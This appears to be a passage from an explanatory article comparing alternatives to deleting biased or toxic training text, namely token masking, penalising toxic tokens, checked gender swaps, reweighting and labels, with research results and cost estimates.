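Wang and colleagues tested masking for that second purpose. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about 4 billion tokens, 5 percent of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They trained one version normally on all of this text. In a second, they masked every sentence that a classifier rated possibly or definitely toxic, and these sentences contained more than half of the Reddit tokens. In a third, they trained the model to assign lower probability to the definitely toxic tokens.

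The normally trained model wrote significantly more toxic text than all the others. The models trained with toxic tokens masked or penalised avoided most of that increase, and classifiers using their internal activations recognised toxic comments better than those using the normally trained model's. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the improvement depended on including the toxic ones. The advantage lasted through instruction tuning on 150,000 examples. Penalising toxic tokens raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text from about 17.1 to 17.9, but masking them did not raise it.

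Masking could therefore avoid the loss of ability to recognise toxic text that Longpre and colleagues found with stricter document filters. It may also reduce toxic output more than such filters do. It did for Coalson and colleagues, but they also used a different method to choose the text.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) applies masking during fine-tuning. The method scores every token for safety risk and masks the riskiest share across the whole dataset, so an example can lose anywhere from none of its tokens to many, depending on its risk. The researchers report that this balances safety and usefulness better than dropping whole examples. They tested for unsafe behaviour, and no published test appears to show whether masking during fine-tuning reduces social bias.

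### When to choose an alternative to removal

Removal is still the simplest choice for a short hateful post that contains nothing else worth learning. The alternatives make more sense when the bias comes from the balance of the dataset or when deletion would discard too much useful text.

| Situation | Better option than removal | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text links jobs or traits to one gender | Checked swaps | A language model to make the checks, and a person to read a sample |
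| A group has little text, but more is available | Add text about or by the group | Finding and screening it |
| A group has little text, and no more is available | Moderate reweighting | Memorised or amplified passages |
| Toxic text in a pretraining corpus | Labels | Scoring the whole corpus; users may be able to call up the toxic behaviour |
| Harmful passages in otherwise useful documents | Token masking | A classifier for short passages and control of the training code |

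For a small fine-tuning set, checking by hand can make up for the weaknesses of automatic swapping. If 16 percent of 10,000 one-sentence examples need a gender swap, a person can check all 1,600 swaps in about 13 hours at 30 seconds each. Swapping religious terms is rarely worthwhile because most changes would need correcting or rejecting. Finding a few dozen good new examples about the missing group would probably take less time and produce more accurate text.

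Budget matters more with a larger dataset. Reweighting needs only word counts. Simple swaps need little more than a word list, but they make too many errors to use unchecked. Checked swaps require at least one language-model call for each sentence they change. Masking needs a score for every token or sentence, and a hosted fine-tuning service may not offer it. But many fine-tuning programs can already exclude the user's request from the loss. For a dataset of racist requests and good refusals, that setting keeps the request as context and trains the model only on the refusal, at no extra expense.
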